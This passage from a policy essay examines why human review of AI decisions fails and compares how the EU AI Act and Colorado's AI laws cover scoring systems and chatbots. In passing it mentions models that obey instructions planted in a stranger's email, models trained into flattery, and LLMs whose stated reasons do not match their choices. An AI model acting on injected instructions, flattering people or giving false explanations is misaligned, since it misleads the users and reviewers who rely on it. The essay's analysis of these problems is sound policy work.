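Human involvement is increasingly seen as necessary when machines make decisions about people, according to the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), but human review can fail badly. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had taken an English test for someone applying to stay in Britain. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings over three years. Two employees had to agree that a result was invalid before ETS declared it so, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled visas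 and began deportations.

A flag rate of 97 per cent should have made anyone suspicious, but the reviewers may have seen only one case at a time, like the doctors with the sepsis alarm. Hoffmann also suspects automation bias, which experiments have measured more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested category for each. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column below combines the two accuracy figures to estimate the overall result for those 40:

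| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Only the most experienced radiologists matched that, so review by the others produced worse results than accepting the suggestions unreviewed. The experiment used an artificially high error rate. Real tools may be wrong less often, but rare errors are not necessarily easier to notice.

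Human oversight can fail even when people do not trust an AI too much. The European Commission's policy researchers asked about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) added that they were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, and concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

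Reviewers may also lack the freedom to disagree. Many American states require doctors to consult NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, before prescribing certain drugs. In some states the police can see the records without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, leaving some patients in pain without the medicine they need.

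### People checking text

People also struggle to pick out the correct parts of an LLM's answer. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, and 34.0 per cent of their suggestions were correct. Participants finally listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 per cent of those were correct, because they left out many of the correct suggestions along with the mistakes.

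Professionals are better at telling when an LLM is wrong, but not reliably. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. The doctors who benefit most from an LLM may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong, as with the inexperienced radiologists.

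Reviewing text also takes time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 per cent of the replies an AI drafted. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that correcting a draft may take longer than writing a reply. An organisation that introduces AI to save time has a reason to rush the review.

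Review can work very well when the reviewer knows what the text should say. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Speech recognition need not involve an LLM, but checking its output is similar to checking an LLM's. A doctor who was at the appointment can remember what the patient said, though omissions are still hard to spot because there is no wrong sentence to correct.

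Human review fails in some of the same ways for LLMs and other machine learning systems. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, and another in which an LLM only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help, so reviewers reject good advice from both kinds of system as well as accepting bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. How hard an answer is to check may matter more than the type of model. For example, a lawyer can look up a citation, but an ETS employee had no certain way of knowing whose voice was on a recording.

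Fluent text might make people defer even more than scores do, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. A clearer difference is that reviewers of scores often overlook a pattern across many cases, which statistics can reveal, while reviewers of text may overlook one false or missing detail on a long page. Checking text therefore requires the original source and enough time to read it.

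### Which harms should come first?

Safeguards cost money, so developers and governments have to decide which harms to tackle first. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers name with those that researchers name and with recorded harm. They collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were copies or unfilled templates. The rest yielded 2,863 distinct risks. The researchers then used an LLM to help sort developers' risks, 967 risks from MIT's repository and 869 entries in the AI Incident Database into the same categories:

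| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of control by users | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The developers' percentages count repeated mentions, so commonly used wording counts for more. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of incidents, and Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot for both developers and researchers. The evidence is stronger for developers, since researchers' 17 per cent for malicious use is not far below its 22 per cent share of incidents. Even for developers, the comparison is not quite fair. Most models on Hugging Face are language models, while many scams use faked faces and voices, which the developer of a text model has little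 reason to mention. Developers also list fraud as a risk only once, however many people lose money to it.

Hoffmann concludes that capability has so far been only weakly related to the risk of harm, and she objects to the many policies that single out the most capable models, often using training compute as a proxy for capability. Such rules would miss the many harms in her examples that came from single-purpose systems, such as the Starbucks scheduler. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI failure, such as an error or a biased output, and most incidents were unintentional.

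Her cases show that weak systems can do serious harm, but they do not establish how harm varies with capability, because the sample gives no rate of harm per use and the 89 failures are not broken down by type of model.

There is still a reasonable case for giving general-purpose models priority, because a fault in one LLM can now affect many decisions that separate systems used to make, such as screening job applicants and sorting patients' messages. Many products also combine an LLM with a narrower model. Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to find urgent messages and an LLM to draft replies to the others. If the classifier misses a message describing a heart attack, the LLM may draft a reassuring reply, and the doctor will see a polished answer to a message marked as routine. Testing each model separately could miss this danger. Checking the LLM before release would not be enough, because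 the clinic decides which messages count as urgent and how the two models work together.

Rare catastrophes provide a stronger argument for focusing on capability. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release would be 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. Four years without one is almost no evidence against such a risk. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, although the incident databases would show none. Rao and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they describe researchers' attention to slow, rarely recorded harms as forward-looking.

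Those numbers are invented, and anyone can justify almost any priority by choosing a large enough disaster. The argument requires evidence that a model could cause such a disaster, and that evidence has to come from tests instead of past incidents. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests provide some, because the newest models broke into a network that an earlier one could not. For that danger, it makes sense to regulate models by capability, with computing power as a rough but convenient proxy. Regulators using either measure would not have identified the hospital score as dangerous, so a government that regulated only the most powerful models would leave the patients it was used on unprotected.

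## How the EU and Colorado laws draw the line

Lawmakers can regulate AI by its use, such as choosing tenants, or by the kind of model. The European Union does both. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024. In 2026 it replaced that law with a narrower one on automated decisions and passed a separate law on chatbots.

### Four differences that matter to regulators

Wang and Barocas, with Andrew Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, argue that regulators designed most of their tools for predictive AI, and that generative AI differs in four ways that weaken those tools.

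One difference is that generative models have more varied uses. Predictive systems mostly help institutions make decisions about people, so hiring, lending and housing raise similar concerns about fairness, explanation and privacy. People use a generative model for children's stories, legal briefs and computer code. These uses have little in common except the model's technical features, such as its size. Rules based on those features tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

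General models are also harder to evaluate because they have no single task to test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. Wang and Barocas object that the harm depends partly on who uses the model, for what, and in what kind of organisation, and that a test of the model alone cannot capture these factors.

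Generative AI also raises legal questions about defamation, cloned voices, copied books and help with weapons, which predictive AI seldom did. Each falls under a separate area of law with its own experts. Copyright lawyers have spent decades working out when copying is fair. Specialists in biological weapons rely on controlling materials and acting before they are certain of the danger. A single AI law could easily leave out the people who know most about a particular harm.

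The last difference is the supply chain. The developer of a predictive system often works with the customer and knows what the system is for. An LLM may pass from its developer to a company that adapts it, then to another that builds it into a product, and finally to an employer. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a company could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. American law can hold a supplier liable for a defective part, but that rule depends on a court being able to tell the part from the finished product. Once a company has trained an LLM further, nobody can separate the original model from the changes.

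These differences are largest for the model itself and shrink once someone gives it a fixed task. A résumé screener built on an LLM has a known purpose and a known customer, and an auditor can test it with a fixed prompt. That supports Wang and Barocas's main advice to regulate how people use AI and the consequences.

### The case for regulating models

Rules about uses last longer than rules about techniques and are harder to dodge. Wang and Barocas give the example of the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered by one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce the same commercially useful traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky.

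They would allow rules based on technical features only under three conditions:

1. Regulating the use would demonstrably not work.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

One possible example of a justified technical rule is a requirement that image generators have filters against sexual images of real people, because the harm is immediate and the images are hard to remove. Another is a ban on facial recognition, such as those some American states and cities have adopted. Facial recognition is predictive, so the case for a technical rule does not depend on whether a system is generative.

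The most common technical rule is a threshold for computing power. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A standard estimate for a language model is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the text would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The model would probably be somewhat better, but nothing suggests that its dangers would change suddenly at that point.

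Supporters of thresholds have a good practical case, which Wang and Barocas set out fairly. A regulator can check computing power before anyone uses the model, and small developers know that the rules do not apply to them. Acting early matters most for catastrophes such as pandemics, which lawsuits cannot undo. But developers can now get strong results from less training computation, so any fixed threshold will need revision. The EU's threshold also does not count the computation a model uses while answering, which is an increasingly important source of ability.

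A purely use-based law would also place duties on the business using the model, which is the party least able to fix the faults behind several harms that are wholly or partly specific to LLMs. A dental practice that connects an assistant to its email can limit the assistant's permissions, but it cannot stop the model from treating a stranger's message as an instruction. Only the developer can retrain the model, remove a memorised novel from it, or change the reward that made it flatter people.

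Wang and Barocas agree that model developers should bear some responsibility, partly because developers are few and control the systems they release. The disagreement is about which models the law should cover. Prompt injection and memorisation affect models trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ calculations, so a computing threshold suits those harms poorly. It makes more sense for dangers that grow with a model's ability, such as hacking.

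Even for catastrophes, regulating models may not be the best approach. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, laboratory equipment and skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license the researchers who handle them. These controls help whether the attacker learned the method from an LLM or a textbook. Wang and Barocas warn that AI could weaken them by finding a way to make a weapon from unrestricted materials, so regulators have to ask which barriers AI lowers.

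### The EU's two tracks

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems cover a list of uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, and design it so that people can oversee it. An organisation that uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone competent to supervise it.

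The other track covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

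An LLM used for hiring falls under both tracks. If a software company builds a résumé ranker on another company's LLM, the LLM's developer has the general-purpose duties and the software company has the high-risk ones. Amazon's abandoned résumé model would also have been high-risk, because the list covers systems by what they are used for, whatever technique they use. This is sensible because the harm to applicants is much the same.

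An employer might instead paste résumés into a chatbot that its developer never intended for hiring. Wang and Barocas note that under the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose can become its legal provider. Few small employers are likely to know that they could then owe a provider's duties, including technical documentation for a model whose inner workings they have never seen.

### The 2026 amendment

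The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. The amendment also banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, after the Grok images caused an international outcry. This ban is close to the technical rules Wang and Barocas would allow, because it prevents the images from being made instead of punishing someone after they have spread.

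The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. These standards turn the law's general requirements into tests a company can run. For example, the Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", but a company selling a credit score needs to know how to measure that and what result is good enough.

The delay leaves older kinds of AI with fewer rules than newer ones for now. Officials may have had less time for high-risk systems such as credit scoring because of their work on LLMs, but showing that would take evidence about how they divided their staff or budgets. The official explanation does not support it, and neither does the order of the dates, because the original 2024 timetable already had the general-purpose duties starting a year before most of the high-risk ones.

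The Act's high-risk duties therefore will not apply to a European employer's résumé ranker until December 2027, even if the ranker is biased. Laws on discrimination and data protection already apply. If the ranker uses an LLM, the LLM's developer must document the model, but that documentation will not show how the ranker scores older applicants when it uses the employer's prompt.

### Colorado's two attempts

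Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, the legislature postponed it to June 2026, and Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have enforced it, called it "really problematic". On 14 May 2026, Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares the two laws in its summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

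| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI that makes consequential decisions or is a substantial factor in them | Technology whose output "materially influences" consequential decisions |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people about the technology and explain bad outcomes |
| Checks by companies | Risk-management policies and impact assessments | None of these |
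| Rights after a bad outcome | Explanation and appeal, among others | Explanation, correction of wrong data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Start | Never took effect | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

Consequential decisions are those about education, jobs, homes, loans, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. Software materially influences such a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that this is broad, because a tool need only guide or assist a decision. California's rules, which start on the same day, cover only tools that substantially replace human judgement. They do not apply if a trained employee analyses a score and can overrule it. But employees who can overrule a score may still defer to it, as the voice-recognition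 reviewers seem to have done.

Because of its exceptions, the Colorado act does not cover some of the best-documented older harms. A Colorado hospital and its software supplier are exempt from most of the act, so a hospital using the biased risk score would have to give patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology. The act covers public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so a system like the Dutch one might also be exempt. The act also excludes routine staff scheduling.

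Dropping the impact assessments may matter more than any single exception. An explanation helps a person whose file contains a mistake, but it does not help much when the model has the wrong target, because every fact in the file may be correct. The hospital's patients could have checked all their medical bills without discovering that the score treated low spending as good health. Finding that pattern required the records of thousands of people, and an assessment would at least have given a company a reason to look for it. The act also does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction.

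People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the court will divide the blame between the developer and the organisation that used the system. The developer is liable only if the organisation used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This rule is one way to assign liability across generative AI's long supply chain, but it gives an LLM developer a reason to say as little as possible about using its model for hiring.

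### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Weiser to block the 2024 act. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the act violated xAI's right to free speech. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment that disfavoured a group, but exempted measures meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to xAI, Grok would have had to adopt the state's views on these subjects in its answers.

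xAI also argued in its complaint that the act regulated business far outside Colorado, used terms such as "high-risk" that were too vague, and denied people equal protection by exempting diversity measures. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the act would pressure companies to adjust their systems by race and other characteristics until the differences between groups disappeared.

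The free speech argument is easier to make when a law for scoring systems also covers language models. Colorado's 2024 act applied to AI that generated "any content, decision, prediction, or recommendation" used as a basis for a consequential decision. Unlike a credit score, an LLM's output can include opinions about racial justice, so its developer can more plausibly describe a rule about bias as a rule about speech. The argument may still be wrong, because a landlord who asks Grok to rank tenants wants a decision, and the ranking can discriminate however the model answers political questions.

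xAI had to claim that Grok was high-risk to show that the act affected it. It wrote that personnel staff can use Grok to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up lending decisions. That claim may be less useful against the 2026 act, which requires a developer to give customers documentation only if the system was marketed, configured or licensed for consequential decisions. The new act also drops xAI's strongest target, the definition of algorithmic discrimination at the centre of its complaint. The company could still object to the required disclosures or to the act's reach beyond Colorado.

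The case is on hold under a court order of 27 April that both sides requested, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Weiser may not enforce the 2024 act, or any replacement passed in that session, or investigate violations of either until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law. The order also bars later enforcement over violations that occur before then.

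Under the order, the 28 days for that request run from the final adoption of rules to implement the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* also ties the deadline to a step by the attorney general, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine put it at 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the new act. The court record up to 16 November contains no request for an injunction and no amended complaint, which fits the later deadline. Weiser must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. If he adopts them that day, xAI will have until 29 January, and enforcement will have to wait at least two weeks after the court's decision. The new act may therefore apply for weeks or months before anyone can enforce it.

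### A tenant score and a landlord's chatbot

Renting a home is a useful test of both laws because a landlord can use either kind of system. Suppose a company sells a score from 0 to 100 for a tenant's risk of damaging a flat. An applicant scores 82, and the landlord asks for a deposit of two months' rent instead of one.

The example comes from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department revised in October. Under that draft, the landlord would have to give the applicant the score and explain that it was based on their rental history and credit score. If the history wrongly included someone else's broken window, the applicant could have it corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The applicant could not learn from this whether the scores were usually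 right or whether they were higher for members of one ethnic group.

The EU's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness but not private renting as such. A score that predicts whether a tenant will fail to pay rent would probably count as high-risk, while one that predicts property damage might not, even if a landlord uses both for the same decision.

Now suppose the landlord uses a chatbot. The answer depends on the question:

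| Tool | Colorado's 2026 act | EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for unpaid rent | Covered | Probably apply |
| Score for property damage | Covered | Unclear |
| Chatbot explaining the law on deposits | Not covered | Do not apply |
| Chatbot summarising five applications | Not covered if it only summarises | Probably do not apply |
| Chatbot choosing the best of five applicants | Covered if the landlord relies on its choice | Apply if it judges creditworthiness |

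The same model can move from the third row to the last within a minute. In the EU, its developer has the duties that apply to general-purpose models in all three chatbot cases, but these duties concern the model, not the applicants.

Colorado's act has an exception for systems that give "consumers" information in ordinary language. It applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the system for consequential decisions, and if the terms of use forbid using its output in them. The word "consumers" may not include a landlord acting in business. A landlord who asks a chatbot to choose a tenant therefore probably cannot rely on the exception.

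That landlord would then have to explain the chatbot's part in the decision. The August draft requires specific reasons and disallows vague ones. The maker of a simple score can work out which inputs raised it, but an LLM's stated reasons may have nothing to do with its choice, as in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks. The landlord might believe a clear, specific but false explanation and pass it on to the applicant.

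The chatbot's developer may not have to give the landlord any documentation if it never marketed the model for choosing tenants. But under the draft, a company that builds a tenant-screening product on someone else's LLM must get, as far as possible, whatever documentation the LLM's developer has to produce, and pass it on to its customers.

### Separate definitions and the gaps between them

Colorado's other new law, the Chatbot Safety Act, deals with conversations instead of decisions and covers some of the same risks as California's SB 243. The draft rules describe a continuous conversation as one that can survive pauses and run across several threads or chatbot characters. They also refer to tested methods of assessing suicidal thoughts. The law needs its own definitions because these provisions would make no sense for a credit score. A right to correct one's rental history would also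 do little for someone whose chatbot encourages a delusion.

Separate definitions let lawmakers match each harm with a suitable remedy, and make it harder for a company to comply with a weak general rule while ignoring a specific danger. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay submitted joint comments in October urging stronger rules for both automated decisions and chatbots.

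A company could avoid both acts by designing its product to fall outside their definitions. Suppose a letting agency replaces its tenant score with an internal assistant that writes a paragraph about each applicant. One mentions "a long and stable career", another "some unexplained gaps". The assistant gives no number or ranking, so the agency calls its output a summary, which the automated decisions act excludes. Under the August draft, the Chatbot Safety Act would not cover the assistant either, because only the agency's own staff can use it. Yet the wording could influence the letting agent as much as a score would, and might be harder to audit.

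The agency's argument should fail if the paragraphs contain inferences that affect who gets the flat, because the exclusion does not cover such inferences. But someone would have to prove the effect. The legislature let the attorney general write presumptions about material influence, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invites public comment on how to define it. A presumption could shift the burden of proof from a rejected tenant to the agency, which would then have to show that its summaries did not matter.

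The US Chamber of Commerce wants a narrower rule. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on its behalf that the October draft's presumption goes beyond the act. He also asks the department to estimate the costs and to give companies at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which he says is too indefinite for companies to plan around.

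The complaint about uncertainty is fair, especially for a small landlord, since the act has no exemption for small organisations. But a narrow definition of influence would give companies a reason to replace scores with written assessments. A clearer rule might presume influence whenever software evaluates an applicant and the person deciding reads the result before making the decision, whether the result is a number or a paragraph. The rule could exclude software that only copies facts from the application, such as income and moving date.
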